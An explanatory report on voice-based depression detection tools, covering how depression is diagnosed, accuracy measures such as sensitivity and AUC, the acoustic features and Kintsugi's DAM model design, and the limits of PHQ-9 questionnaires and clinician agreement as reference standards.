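# Voice-Based Depression Detection Tools: Clinical Validity and Regulatory Status

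## Depression, its diagnosis and the uses proposed for voice tools

Voice-based depression detection tools are computer programs that take a recording of a person speaking, sometimes less than half a minute long, and estimate whether that person is depressed or how severely. Acoustic models score only the sound of the speech: its pitch, loudness, pauses and voice quality. Other tools also analyse the words. Both kinds start from something clinicians noticed long before software could measure it, which is that depressed people often speak less, more slowly and with less movement in pitch. Uy, Shaaban and Arnaout (2026), in *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health*, reviewed 68 studies and found this pattern to be common in depression, though not uniform. (A biomarker is a measurable sign of a bodily or mental state.)

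### How clinicians diagnose depression

Most of these tools target major depressive disorder, which a trained person diagnoses by asking questions and listening to the answers. Clinicians in the United States, and many elsewhere, use the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, whose current edition is the DSM-5-TR. Its criteria, listed in UpToDate's *DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024), require five or more symptoms within the same two weeks, and these must mark a change from the person's previous functioning. At least one must be depressed mood or a loss of interest or pleasure. The others include poor sleep, changed appetite, fatigue, trouble concentrating, feelings of worthlessness and thoughts of death. Symptoms that clearly come from another medical condition do not count.

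The American Psychiatric Association, in *Chapter 1. Use of the Manual* (2022), tells clinicians that they cannot diagnose by checking off symptoms and must also judge severity and context. The symptoms must usually also cause significant distress or impair the person's work, relationships or other functioning. The association includes this requirement because many mental disorders have no clear biological marker, so symptoms alone cannot fully separate illness from ordinary low mood. Judging impairment often takes information from relatives as well as from the patient.

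No laboratory test or scan can diagnose depression, according to the Cleveland Clinic. The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) explains in *Depression* that thyroid disorders, viruses and some medicines can cause the same symptoms, and that a physical examination, an interview and laboratory tests help to rule out these causes. Researchers who need a more uniform diagnosis use a structured clinical interview such as the SCID-5, in which a clinician follows fixed questions to decide whether the patient meets the diagnostic criteria.

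Questionnaires measure the symptoms of depression but can't diagnose it on their own. In the most common one, the PHQ-9, patients rate how often they have had each of nine symptoms from 0 to 3, for a maximum total of 27. A total of 10 or more usually counts as a positive result. The PHQ-8, a version with eight questions, has a maximum of 24. The items follow the DSM criteria, but a person with an untreated thyroid disorder and a person with major depression can both score 14, so an interview is still needed to tell them apart. Many voice tools learn to predict a questionnaire total, and even a perfect prediction of that total would not be a diagnosis.

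### Who would act on a voice score

Developers and researchers have proposed voice scores for screening, supporting diagnosis, monitoring treatment, measuring outcomes in drug trials and self-tracking. In each use, different people would see the score, and a wrong score would cause a different kind of harm.

Screening means testing people who have no diagnosis or recognised symptoms to find the few who need a fuller assessment. A family doctor or nurse would act on the result. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent panel that advises on preventive care, recommends depression screening for all adults. Its *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023) adds that every positive result should lead to further assessment to confirm the diagnosis. Grace Chang, chief executive of the American company Kintsugi, addressed advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)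 in November 2025. According to the agency's meeting summary, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), she described software that screens for depression and anxiety during routine conversations.

In Britain, by contrast, the UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers, declined to recommend screening adults for depression in 2020. *UK NSC consults on screening for depression in adults* (2026) lists the reasons, which include the large number of people the test would wrongly identify and doubts about whether screening reduces the harm depression does and whether treating mild depression prevents worse depression later. A new survey of the evidence, which the committee opened to consultation until 3 August 2026, found too little new research to justify a fuller review. A more accurate test, whether by voice or by questionnaire,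 would wrongly identify fewer people but would not resolve the other doubts.

Diagnostic support comes later than screening, once a patient has reported symptoms or a clinician suspects a problem. The clinician would treat the score as one more finding. Psychiatrists already listen to the voice as part of the mental status exam, their structured observation of a patient, but the psychiatrist John Torous of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center told MDedge in *Vocal Biomarkers a Tell for Mental Health Status?* that the voice is "only one piece of information". The tool's task is also harder than in screening, because nearly all the patients have some problem and the tool has to separate depression from anxiety, exhaustion or bipolar disorder. About half of the studies that Uy and colleagues reviewed instead compared patients with healthy volunteers. Jay Gupta, who spoke for the FDA at the November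 2025 meeting, listed the dangers of diagnostic software in mental health as inaccurate or misread outputs, late detection of a crisis and the wrong treatment.

In monitoring, the patient already has a diagnosis, and the treating clinician wants to know whether treatment is working. Antidepressants usually take four to eight weeks to work, according to NIMH, and sleep, appetite and concentration often improve before mood does, so a cheap measure that patients could repeat at home is appealing. Monitoring requires a tool to detect change in one person over time, and a model that distinguishes depressed people from healthy people may do this poorly. *The VOICE-DEP study protocol* (Zabalza-Zudaire, Sayar-Beristain and colleagues, 2026) describes a Spanish pilot study of whether voice changes along with the severity of depression. The researchers plan to record 25 patients with moderate or severe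 depression at the start and then at 30, 60, 90 and 120 days, each time during an interview in which a clinician rates severity.

A drug trial would use the voice score as an endpoint, one of the outcomes by which researchers judge whether the drug worked. The trial's sponsor and statisticians act on group averages, so an error in one participant's score matters little. A systematic error could mislead the whole trial, for example if the drug dries the mouth and alters the voice without lifting mood. This use remains rare. Uy and colleagues found only one randomised trial among their 68 studies, and it measured voice as a secondary endpoint.

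In self-tracking, a phone app gives the score directly to the user, with no professional involved. The user may then see a doctor, do nothing or worry. The most serious risk is a falsely reassuring score, since no interview follows to catch the mistake.

### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Anyone who acts on a screening score needs to know how often it misses depression and how often it flags people who are not depressed. The USPSTF reports that the PHQ-9 questionnaire, checked against clinical interviews, correctly identifies 85% of people with major depression and 85% of those without it. At those rates, if 1,000 adults filled it in and 100 of them were depressed, it would miss 15 of the 100 and wrongly flag 135 of the other 900.

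| | Depressed (100) | Not depressed (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 85 | 135 |
| Test negative | 15 | 765 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, here 85 of 100, or 85%. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears, here 765 of 900, also 85%. Each figure comes from a single column of the table. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are depressed, comes from the top row and changes with how common depression is among the people tested.

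Accuracy, the share of all results that are correct, is a poor measure of a test when most people tested don't have depression. If 100 of 1,000 people had depression, a test that declared everyone healthy would be 90% accurate but would miss all 100.

Most voice tools produce a score, and the maker picks a cut-off above which the result counts as positive. For example, if three depressed speakers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three others score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, a cut-off of 0.8 flags one depressed speaker and nobody else. A cut-off of 0.35 flags all three depressed speakers but also one who is not depressed. A company can therefore increase sensitivity by lowering the cut-off or specificity by raising it, but a gain in one usually reduces the other.

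The AUC (area under the curve) summarises how well the scale performs without fixing a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. The six speakers make nine such pairs, and the depressed speaker scores higher in seven, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. A good AUC does not guarantee that any single cut-off suits a particular clinic, and comparing severely ill patients with very healthy people can inflate it.

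### From a good measurement to a useful test

A tool can measure well and still be no use to a patient. Evaluators separate the steps in between.

Analytical validity is whether the software measures features such as pitch or pause length accurately and produces the same result when someone repeats the recording. The microphone alone can affect this. Zabalza-Zudaire and colleagues chose an ordinary conference-call microphone because hospitals can afford it. They accepted that it may make fine measures of vocal steadiness less precise, and will keep the same device and placement throughout to limit the problem.

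A tool is clinically valid if its output corresponds to the condition in the people for whom it is meant. Average pitch is easy for software to measure but does not meet this standard. *The Role of Voice Acoustics in Depression Assessment* pooled earlier results and found that the average pitch of depressed people was 1.82 Hz below that of comparison groups, which was not a statistically significant difference. Adult speaking voices range from roughly 100 to 220 Hz, so a gap that small would be indistinguishable from ordinary differences between speakers. The paper nevertheless calls average pitch a promising avenue for early detection, which is hard to reconcile with this result. Pitch may still help when combined with other features, or when the tool measures how much it varies. Features that doctors can easily understand, such as slower speech, are not necessarily valid either. Uy and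 colleagues warn that such features may be weakly validated, or may work in a laboratory task and fail in conversation.

Clinical utility, the last step, is whether using a tool improves care or health. The PHQ-8 has reasonable clinical validity, but a US trial, CODIACS-QoL, gave no sign that screening with it helped patients. The trial enrolled 1,500 patients who had recently had a heart attack or a similar cardiac emergency and had no history of depression. One group had PHQ-8 screening, with a notice to the doctor and organised treatment for those who screened positive, a second had only the screening and the notice, and a third had neither. After 18 months, according to the evidence map in the UK National Screening Committee's *Screening for depression in adults* (2026), quality-adjusted life-years had changed by the same amount in all three groups, and patients had spent 343, 351 and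 339 days free of depression. Most of these patients presumably were not depressed, so an average over everyone could hide a benefit to a few.

The same evidence map includes a far larger study from Taiwan, which compared nearly five million adults who were screened for depression at a health check with as many who were not. Screened people were more likely to start treatment for depression and had a 7% lower risk of psychiatric hospitalisation, but there was no difference in suicide. People who attend health checks differ from those who don't, and statistical weighting may not remove all of that difference. The USPSTF reviewed earlier trials and judged that screening has a moderate net benefit, provided that people who screen positive go on to diagnosis and care. Any benefit from a voice tool would also depend heavily on what happens after the test.

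### The case for voice tools

The strongest argument for voice tools is that the current system misses many people with depression. The USPSTF cites estimates that clinicians identify only about half of patients with major depression, and that 35% of American adults with a depressive disorder receive care within a year of its onset. The task force found no figures on how many American adults are screened for depression, although low screening rates are a common explanation. It did identify plausible obstacles to screening, including the short time primary care doctors have with each patient. A voice tool that scored a conversation already taking place would take almost none of that time.

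Diagnosis also relies on what patients choose to say. *Voice of the Patient* (2026), an editorial in the *Journal of Clinical Psychiatry*, describes psychiatry as a discipline at a disadvantage, with questionnaires and interviews that all remain subjective. In *Performance of Automatic Speech Analysis in Detecting Depression*, Maran, Braquehais and colleagues (2025) add that results vary with the interviewer's experience and the patient's willingness to disclose, and that clinicians testing the DSM-5 criteria for major depression agreed with one another strikingly little. They argue that the sound of speech is harder to fake than an answer on a form. That may be true, but 51 of the 105 studies in their review used the PHQ-8 or PHQ-9, both self-report questionnaires, as the reference standard. A model trained to reproduce self-reported scores takes on their biases, even if the voice recordings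 themselves are objective.

Maran and colleagues also point to the shortage of clinicians. Richer countries have roughly nine psychiatrists for every 100,000 people, while poorer ones can have as few as one for every ten million. Phone software could reach people who will never see a psychiatrist. But someone has to assess every positive screen, so a tool that finds more cases lengthens the queue unless it also rules out people whom clinicians would otherwise have to see. The shortage is a stronger argument for using these tools in monitoring, where a reliable remote measure might replace some visits.

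The American Psychiatric Association's January 2026 web article *Vocal Biomarkers for Mental Health* describes voice analysis as "not yet ready for use in practice", but lists diagnosis, measurement of severity and monitoring as possible uses. It cites encouraging results, including a study of nearly 15,000 adults in which software correctly identified moderate to severe depression more than 70% of the time from 25 seconds of speech. The study compared the software's results with a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more, so it shows agreement with a questionnaire. The association is concerned about technical problems, the lack of common standards, and how well the tools perform in real settings and across different populations.

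Independent reviewers have reached much the same position. Maran and colleagues regard speech analysis as a complement to other assessment, with limited readiness as a standalone tool. Muntean-Codrea, Nemeș and colleagues (2026), in *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning*, found that none of the 37 evaluations they checked combined adequate sample size, testing on independently collected data, prospective design, use in a real setting and explainable results.

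Future editions of the DSM may include such measures. On 28 January 2026, the American Psychiatric Association announced proposals to include biological markers in a future DSM, with data from wearable devices among the candidates (*APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM*). According to Becker's Behavioral Health, the association acknowledges in its paper on the subject that no such marker is validated for routine use (*APA explores biomarkers’ potential to reshape mental health diagnosis*).

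## How a voice recording becomes a depression score

Depression can interfere with both the planning and the muscle movements needed for speech. A speaker decides what to say, finds the words and puts them in order, then moves the breathing muscles, vocal folds, tongue and lips to produce the sound. *SpeechDx* (Bhalla, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) places depression's main effect at the planning stage. According to the paper, depression reduces mental engagement and the drive to move, which would explain the slower, sparser and flatter speech that clinicians have long noticed. Longer pauses fit this explanation too, because someone thinking slowly needs more time to find the next phrase.

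Some depressed people move more slowly, which psychiatrists call psychomotor retardation. If this slowing extends to the larynx, it could flatten pitch and keep the vocal folds from closing fully, which makes a voice breathy. Parkinson's disease also slows movement, and according to *The Role of Voice Acoustics in Depression Assessment*, it causes some of the same voice changes, including poor closure of the vocal folds. A sleepless night or a sedating medicine may also slow speech. These changes can therefore suggest that something is wrong, but they don't show that the cause is depression.

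### The measures, and how far they differ in depression

Pitch is the number of times the vocal folds open and close each second. Researchers usually measure pitch variability as the standard deviation of pitch across a recording. Some divide this by the speaker's average pitch, because a spread of 20 Hz is twice as large relative to an average of 100 Hz as to one of 200 Hz.

Jitter measures how unevenly the vocal folds vibrate from one cycle to the next:

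jitter = average of |Tᵢ − Tᵢ₊₁| ÷ average of Tᵢ

Here Tᵢ is the length of cycle i. Four consecutive cycles lasting 5.00, 5.05, 4.98 and 5.03 milliseconds differ by 0.05, 0.07 and 0.05 milliseconds, or 0.057 on average. The average cycle lasts 5.015 milliseconds, so jitter is 0.057 / 5.015, or about 1.1%. Shimmer applies the same calculation to the height of each cycle, so it measures unevenness in loudness.

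The harmonics-to-noise ratio (HNR) compares the regular, repeating part of the voice with the hiss around it:

HNR = 10 × log₁₀(energy in the regular part ÷ energy in the noise)

The harmonics-to-noise ratio (HNR) is about 20 decibels when 99% of a voice's energy is in its regular, repeating part, and about 9.5 decibels when 90% is. Hoarse and breathy voices have low HNRs. Pause measures are the number of silences, their average length, and the share of the recording they fill.

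If the account above is right, depression should lower pitch variability and HNR and raise jitter, shimmer and pause time. *The Role of Voice Acoustics in Depression Assessment* reviewed 17 studies but could combine results only for average pitch, from six of them, because too few studies published usable figures for the other measures. The pooled difference was 1.82 Hz, with a p-value of 0.56, so a difference at least that large would appear more than half the time if depression had no effect on pitch.

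Even the pitch result is shaky. Six studies gave pitch figures for two groups. In a Turkish one, the "cases" were people with rheumatoid arthritis, and in an American one, all 35 participants were patients. A Canadian study is listed with average pitches of 76 Hz for depressed women and 80 Hz for healthy women, far below an ordinary female voice, so those figures are probably in another unit. Only three of the six studies separated men from women. Men's voices are much lower, so a different mix of men and women in the two groups could create or hide a gap of this size.

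Three of the studies show how little the individual results agree. The American study (2001) compared 12 patients with 19 healthy people, the Portuguese study (2021) grouped 112 adults by their answers to a symptom questionnaire, and the Iranian study (2023) compared 30 depressed women with 30 others. The table lists the depressed group's figure first.

| Study | Average pitch (Hz) | Pitch variability (Hz) | HNR (decibels) |
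|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 142.0 / 150.6 | 27.2 / 31.4 | not reported |
| Portugal, women | 181.8 / 191.6 | 19.1 / 20.8 | 14.0 / 14.4 |
| Portugal, men | 151.5 / 124.9 | 24.9 / 20.7 | 12.2 / 10.3 |
| Iran, women | 215.5 / 205.8 | 9.3 / 6.8 | 21.2 / 19.7 |

The American patients and the Portuguese women fit the expected pattern of lower, flatter speech. The Portuguese men and the Iranian women did not fit it on any measure, and those with depression had higher, more variable pitch and clearer voices. The depressed Iranian women also had slightly more jitter but less shimmer (3.74% against 4.23%). The reviewers rated eight of the 17 studies as weak, eight as moderate and only one as strong.

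Briganti and Lechien read the field more favourably in *Speech and Voice Quality as Digital Biomarkers in Depression*, a review of 12 studies. They reported that the studies measuring rhythm and melody consistently found lower pitch and slower speech. By their count, however, ten studies measured pitch but only four measured speech rate and three measured pauses, so the evidence for slower speech is thin. Slower speech and longer pauses remain the most plausible signs, given how depression affects thinking, but the evidence for pitch and voice quality is too mixed to diagnose depression from a single number.

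### From recording to threshold

Developers combine many measurements, and which ones they can use depends on the recording. The studies in *The Role of Voice Acoustics in Depression Assessment* recorded speech at 8,000 to 44,100 samples per second. The lowest rate, typical of telephone recordings, loses every frequency above 4,000 Hz, including much of the hiss in an "s". What people say also matters. All 17 studies had participants read a text aloud. This keeps the words the same, but reading takes little planning, so it may hide the hesitations that depression causes in conversation.

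Next, software separates speech from silence and background sound, a step called voice activity detection. NVIDIA's developer guide *VAD Segmentation* describes a method in which a small model labels each slice of about 30 milliseconds as speech or non-speech, and the program joins neighbouring speech slices into segments. This keeps the depression model from scoring stretches without speech. It also removes the pauses, so a developer who wants to use them has to measure them first.

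A recording of a consultation contains two voices, so the software must also work out who spoke when. Engineers call this diarization, which the guide to DiViMe, a speech-processing toolkit, defines as "deciding to whom the vocalizations belong". If diarization goes wrong, some of the doctor's speech counts towards the patient's score.

The program then converts the patient's speech into features, numbers that describe its sound. A model turns the features into a score, and a threshold turns the score into a result such as "positive". The developer trains the model on recordings from people whose questionnaire totals are known, adjusting its weights until its scores follow those totals.

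### Fixed measures and learned representations

The features can come from a list drawn up by experts. A widely used one is eGeMAPS, the extended Geneva Minimalistic Acoustic Parameter Set, which has 88 measures. Most of them summarise a few dozen basic properties, such as pitch, loudness, jitter, shimmer, HNR and the resonances of the vocal tract, over the whole recording, usually as an average and a measure of spread. The set also includes some simple measures of timing. Researchers can interpret each measure, but the model cannot use anything the list leaves out, and summarising the whole recording obscures events such as a voice that fades at the end of each sentence.

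The alternative is a learned representation, in which a large neural network, usually one built for speech recognition, converts the audio into hundreds of numbers that have no individual names. The network wav2vec 2.0 learns mostly from speech without transcripts, by picking the right sound for each hidden part of the audio from several options. OpenAI's Whisper learns from recordings paired with text. Its encoder turns audio into numbers, and its decoder turns those numbers into words. Depression researchers keep the encoder and train a much smaller model on its output, so they need far fewer recordings of depressed people.

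It is unclear how much these general-purpose networks capture about depression. Bhalla and colleagues froze 12 of them, added a single trainable layer to each and tested them on interview recordings. The AUC for detecting depression ranged from 0.40 for wav2vec 2.0 to 0.65 for a model trained on general audio. Whisper scored 0.55, with a margin of error from 0.37 to 0.72, although it was the strongest across all 27 health and emotion tasks in the benchmark. The study used only 163 recordings for training and 56 for testing, so its results can't rule out a useful signal. A developer who also adjusts the network itself may do better.

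The same researchers trained a layer on emotional speech, some of it by actors, and applied it to the depression recordings without further training. It reached 0.74 to 0.75, higher than any layer trained on depression data, though the test recordings were different. One possible explanation is that 163 interviews are too few to learn from. Another is that such models partly detect whether a person sounds unhappy during the recording, which is different from having a disorder that has lasted at least two weeks.

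### Kintsugi's DAM model, step by step

Companies seldom publish how their models work, but Kintsugi publicly released its *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)* and the code when it closed its commercial operations in February 2026. Kintsugi trained DAM on recordings of people talking for about a minute on subjects unrelated to mental health, such as a favourite hobby. The figures in Kintsugi's *dam-dataset* add up to 34,457 people and about 1,016 hours of audio, including the recordings set aside for testing. The labels are total scores on the PHQ-9 for depression and on the GAD-7, a similar questionnaire, for anxiety.

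DAM needs a recording of one English speaker, preferably with at least 30 seconds of speech after silence is removed. Kintsugi's slides for FDA advisers described a product that analysed 20 seconds. Kintsugi's published preparation code resamples the audio to 16,000 samples a second and scales every recording to the same peak volume. Scaling is sensible because volume depends on the distance to the microphone, but it also removes any overall quietness in a depressed person's voice. The code then cuts the recording into 30-second chunks and converts each into a mel spectrogram, a grid that shows how much energy the sound has in each of 80 frequency bands at each of 3,000 moments. The bands are narrower at low frequencies, roughly as in human hearing.

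Each chunk passes through two copies of the encoder from Whisper-small, the English-only version. Kintsugi adapted the first copy to the task by a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the network's original weights in place and trains a small correction beside them:

new weights = W + (α ÷ r) × B × A

W is one of the network's original tables of weights, and B and A are two smaller tables whose shorter side is r. In Whisper-small, a typical W has 768 rows and 768 columns, or 589,824 weights. Kintsugi set r to 32 and α to 64. B and A together therefore have 49,152 trainable weights, about 8% as many as W, and the correction added to W is twice their product. With fewer weights to adjust, the model is less likely to memorise its training recordings. The second copy of the encoder has no such correction.

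The program averages each encoder's output over the whole recording to get 768 numbers per encoder, then joins the two sets into one list of 1,536. Two shared layers compress the list to 256 numbers and then to 64. The network then splits into two branches, one producing a depression score and the other an anxiety score. Training both branches together lets the model use whatever the two conditions have in common. It may also make the conditions harder to tell apart, which matters if a clinician wants to know which one a patient has.

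The scores are on a different scale from PHQ-9 totals. In *How to un-normalized unquantized predictions*, a user named rfbrito found that they ran from about −2.5 to 0.5 and asked how to convert them. Kintsugi's developers replied that the scale is arbitrary because they had used ordinal regression, which trains a model to give higher scores to people with higher totals but does not fix how far apart the scores are. They added that scores for people with similar PHQ-9 totals overlap substantially, because it is hard to predict a total from 30 seconds of talk on an arbitrary topic.

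By default, thresholds of −0.67 and −0.29 divide the depression scale into three bands. A score below −0.67, such as −0.9, means "no depression" and corresponds to a PHQ-9 total of 9 or less. A score between the thresholds, such as −0.5, means "mild to moderate" (10 to 14), and a score above −0.29, such as −0.1, means "severe" (15 or more). The PHQ-9 itself is usually divided more finely, with 5 to 9 labeled mild and only 20 or above labeled severe.

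Kintsugi also supplies code for an optional indeterminate band. The user chooses a lower and an upper threshold, and the tool returns no result for anyone whose score falls between them. The user also caps the share of people who may go without a result, and the company's examples use caps of 20% and 35%. Sensitivity and specificity are calculated without these people. Suppose that, of 100 depressed people, a tool flags 65, classifies 15 as not depressed and returns no result for 20. Its reported sensitivity is 65 out of 80, or 81%, although it flagged only 65% of the depressed people. Such a band can be useful if someone follows up with the people inside it and the developer publishes its size next to the accuracy figures.

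An earlier Kintsugi model also set doubtful cases aside. The supplement to *Evaluation of an AI-based voice biomarker tool* (Mazur, Costantino and colleagues, 2025) describes a very different design.

| | Earlier model | DAM |
|---|---|---|
| Input features | 40-band mel spectrogram, 20 summary measures of its shape, a learned representation from Meta's data2vec, and a voiceprint of the speaker | 80-band mel spectrogram passed through two Whisper encoders |
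| Compression | A statistical method that keeps 1,024 combined features | Averaging over time, then layers of 256 and 64 |
| Output | A yes-or-no result for moderate to severe depression | A depression score and an anxiety score |
| Doubtful cases | A "further evaluation recommended" group | An optional indeterminate band |

Briganti and Lechien list pitch, jitter and shimmer as the earlier model's measures, but the supplement describes no such inputs. Instead, the model learned patterns from general descriptions of sound.

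The people the model set aside as uncertain varied widely in their symptoms. Their PHQ-9 totals averaged 9.7, just under the usual cut-off of 10, but the standard deviation was 6.1, nearly as wide as the 6.7 in the whole DAM collection. Many of them must have scored as clearly well or clearly depressed on the questionnaire. An uncertain result from this model mostly reflected a voice that was hard to classify and gave little information about how severe the person's symptoms were.

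### Words, microphones and identity

DAM may respond to the words people say, although Kintsugi describes it as using only the acoustic properties of speech and ignoring its meaning. The program discards Whisper's decoder, so it does not produce a transcript, but OpenAI trained the encoder to preserve the sound patterns from which a decoder can recover words. Averaging over time destroys the order of the words, though it may leave traces of which ones occurred. For example, someone who has lost interest in everything may answer a question about hobbies with "I used to", and a model could learn to associate the sound of that phrase with a high PHQ-9 total.

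DAM may rely very little on the words people say, but its model card includes no test of this. Researchers could have depressed and healthy people read the same passage and check whether the scores still separate the two groups. They could also train a simple program to guess the topic of a recording from the 1,536 averaged numbers. A model that used words might be just as accurate, but it would be harder to adapt to a new question or language, and the company's assurance that it ignores what people say would be wrong.

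The microphone also affects the recording. A cheap one may weaken the low frequencies throughout, and DAM corrects for this by shifting the average energy in each frequency band to a fixed profile. The correction works because a microphone multiplies the energy in each band by a roughly constant factor, which becomes a constant addition on the spectrogram's logarithmic scale. It cannot remove echo or background noise, or restore frequencies that a phone line has cut off, and it also erases part of the speaker's timbre. Kintsugi warns that accuracy may fall in noisy or uncontrolled settings. If depressed participants tend to use older phones, a model may learn to recognise the sound of the phone, an example of what researchers call shortcut learning.

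A model can also use information about who is speaking. Mazur and colleagues gave theirs a voiceprint of 512 numbers from software designed to tell people apart. DAM has no such input, but voices still reveal age, sex and accent, and a model can use these to guess how likely depression is without detecting any sign of it. If the same person appears in both the training and the test data, the model can also match the voice to a PHQ-9 total it has already learned. The three parts of Kintsugi's data have 23,743, 6,047 and 5,353 speakers. These add up to 35,143, which is 686 more than the 34,457 different people in the whole dataset, so several hundred people seem to appear in more than one part. The test is therefore not fully speaker-independent, but the repeated speakers are a small fraction of the test data and probably change the results little.

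### What a language-agnostic claim would require

DAM's makers limit it to English, and its encoder comes from OpenAI's English-only version of Whisper. Developers sometimes call other acoustic models "language-agnostic", reasoning that a tool that ignores words should work in any language.

The reasoning is weak in any case, because languages differ in sound as well as vocabulary. Mandarin uses pitch to distinguish words, so its speakers vary their pitch for reasons unrelated to mood. Typical speaking rates and the length of a polite pause also differ between languages. A threshold that suits English speakers could flag many healthy speakers of a language with slower or flatter speech.

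To support the claim, a developer would have to fix the model and its threshold, then test them on depressed and non-depressed speakers of each language, identified by a diagnostic interview or a questionnaire that researchers have validated in that language. Sensitivity and specificity would need to be adequate in each language, since a good average could hide a failure in one. Recording bilingual people in both languages on the same day would be an especially direct check. Their mood would be the same in both recordings, so any consistent difference in score would have to come from the language.

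## The questionnaires and interviews that tools are tested against

Tools such as Kintsugi's DAM learn to predict questionnaire totals, so the questionnaire's errors affect both their training and their test results. Maran and colleagues found that 51 of 105 studies used the PHQ-8 or PHQ-9 as the reference standard, the measure that researchers treat as the right answer. Twenty-three used the Beck Depression Inventory, also a self-report form, and ten used the Hamilton scale, on which a clinician rates symptom severity. At most 17 relied on DSM criteria or on one of two standard diagnostic interviews, the CIDI and the MINI. Eight did not report a reference standard.

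This is partly because 35 of the studies used DAIC-WOZ, the most popular public dataset. It contains 189 interviews between volunteers and a virtual interviewer called Ellie. Its labels are PHQ-8 scores, and the volunteers had no formal clinical diagnosis.

A questionnaire total can be high for reasons other than depression. Someone with severe insomnia could score 3 for poor sleep, 3 for fatigue, 3 for trouble concentrating and 1 for slowed movement. The total of 10 counts as a positive result, although the DSM criteria require low mood or a loss of interest and this person has neither. With a cut-off of 10, changing one answer from "several days" to "more than half the days" can also move a person from 9 to 10 and so from "not depressed" to "depressed", while totals of 10 and 27 get the same label.

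Timing is another source of error, because the PHQ-9 asks about the previous two weeks and a recording made a month later may come from someone whose mood has changed. Maran and colleagues found that 85 of the 105 studies gave too little information to show that the interval was appropriate.

### How closely the PHQ-9 matches an interview

Negeri and colleagues pooled individual results from about 44,500 people who had taken the PHQ-9 and had a diagnostic interview. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* reports that, at a cut-off of 10, sensitivity and specificity against semi-structured interviews such as the SCID were both 85%, the same as the USPSTF's figures. The margin of error for sensitivity was 79% to 89%. *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product*, a study of sleep-clinic patients, cites slightly higher figures of 88% for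 sensitivity and 86% for specificity from a meta-analysis of the same size.

The PHQ-9's measured accuracy depends on the type of interview it is compared with. In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer can add questions and use clinical judgement, whereas in a fully structured one the interviewer reads a script word for word, which may make the results more consistent but less valid (Levis and colleagues, abstract in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)*, 2018). Against fully structured interviews, the PHQ-9's sensitivity at the same cut-off falls to between 67% and 75%. This may be because fully structured interviews classify some mild or passing cases as depression that a clinician would dismiss.

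Accuracy also varies with the population. *The validity and reliability of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening depression* reports that in primary care in Botswana, a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more had a sensitivity of 68.6% and a specificity of 79.6% against the MINI interview, and a cut-off of 9 worked better. *Optimal cut-offs of depression screening tools during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a best cut-off of 11 among 560 university students. A developer who applies a cut-off of 10 everywhere therefore trains the model on labels with different error rates for different groups.

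### How the errors combine

An earlier Kintsugi model had a sensitivity of 71.3% and a specificity of 73.5% against the PHQ-9, according to Healio's *AI-based biomarker tool may serve as a promising aid for depression screening* (2025). Its accuracy against an interview depends on how many of its disagreements with the PHQ-9 involve people the PHQ-9 misclassified.

In the first section's example of 1,000 adults, the PHQ-9 flagged 85 of the 100 depressed people and missed 15. If the voice tool's disagreements with the questionnaire are unrelated to whether the questionnaire was right, the tool flags 71.3% of the 85, or about 61 people. It also flags 26.5% of people with a negative PHQ-9 result, including about 4 of the 15 depressed people the questionnaire missed, so it finds about 65 of the 100 in total.

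sensitivity against interview = 0.85 × 0.713 + 0.15 × 0.265 ≈ 0.65

specificity against interview = 0.85 × 0.735 + 0.15 × 0.287 ≈ 0.67

If the PHQ-9 is slightly better, at 88% for both, the results are 66% and 68%. Either way, the tool scores about six points lower only because it was tested against an imperfect measure.

The questionnaire's and the voice tool's errors are probably not independent, though. The person with insomnia who scores 10 on the PHQ-9 may also speak slowly, so the questionnaire and the tool would both wrongly flag depression. Conversely, some people play down their symptoms on a form but still sound depressed, and a tool that flagged them would be counted wrong against the PHQ-9 and right against an interview. The table shows how many people the tool would flag in each group under three hypothetical patterns of error. In all three, its agreement with the PHQ-9 is the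 same as in Kintsugi's study.

| Pattern of errors | Depressed, PHQ-9 positive (85) | Depressed, PHQ-9 negative (15) | Not depressed, PHQ-9 positive (135) | Not depressed, PHQ-9 negative (765) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 61 | 4 | 96 | 203 | 65% | 67% |
| Tool repeats the PHQ-9's mistakes | 51 | 2 | 106 | 205 | 53% | 65% |
| Tool corrects some of the PHQ-9's mistakes | 74 | 9 | 83 | 198 | 83% | 69% |

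Specificity changes little, but sensitivity ranges from 53% to 83%. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases by comparing a tool only with the PHQ-9, regardless of sample size.

If people misreport their symptoms in ways unrelated to their voices, those errors tend to average out over thousands of training recordings, and the model may end up more accurate than the questionnaire scores it was trained on. But if the questionnaire's errors are correlated with how people sound, as with the tired insomniac, the model learns to reproduce them.

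### How far clinicians agree with one another

Interviews are better than questionnaires for this purpose, but they have errors of their own. Researchers usually measure agreement between two interviewers with kappa, which discounts the agreement they would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Before the DSM-5 was published, field trials tested whether two clinicians who saw the same patient separately would make the same diagnosis. The trials measured agreement with kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For major depressive disorder, kappa was 0.28, which *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* calls "questionable". The Munich psychiatrist Florian Seemüller, in a collection of psychiatrists' views called *DSM-5*, contrasts this with 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder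 and 0.56 for bipolar I disorder.

A kappa of 0.28 is low. If two clinicians each diagnosed depression in 20 of the same 100 patients, they would agree on about 77 patients, compared with 68 by chance. Most of that agreement would be on patients neither had diagnosed. Of the 20 patients one clinician diagnosed, the other would diagnose only eight or nine.

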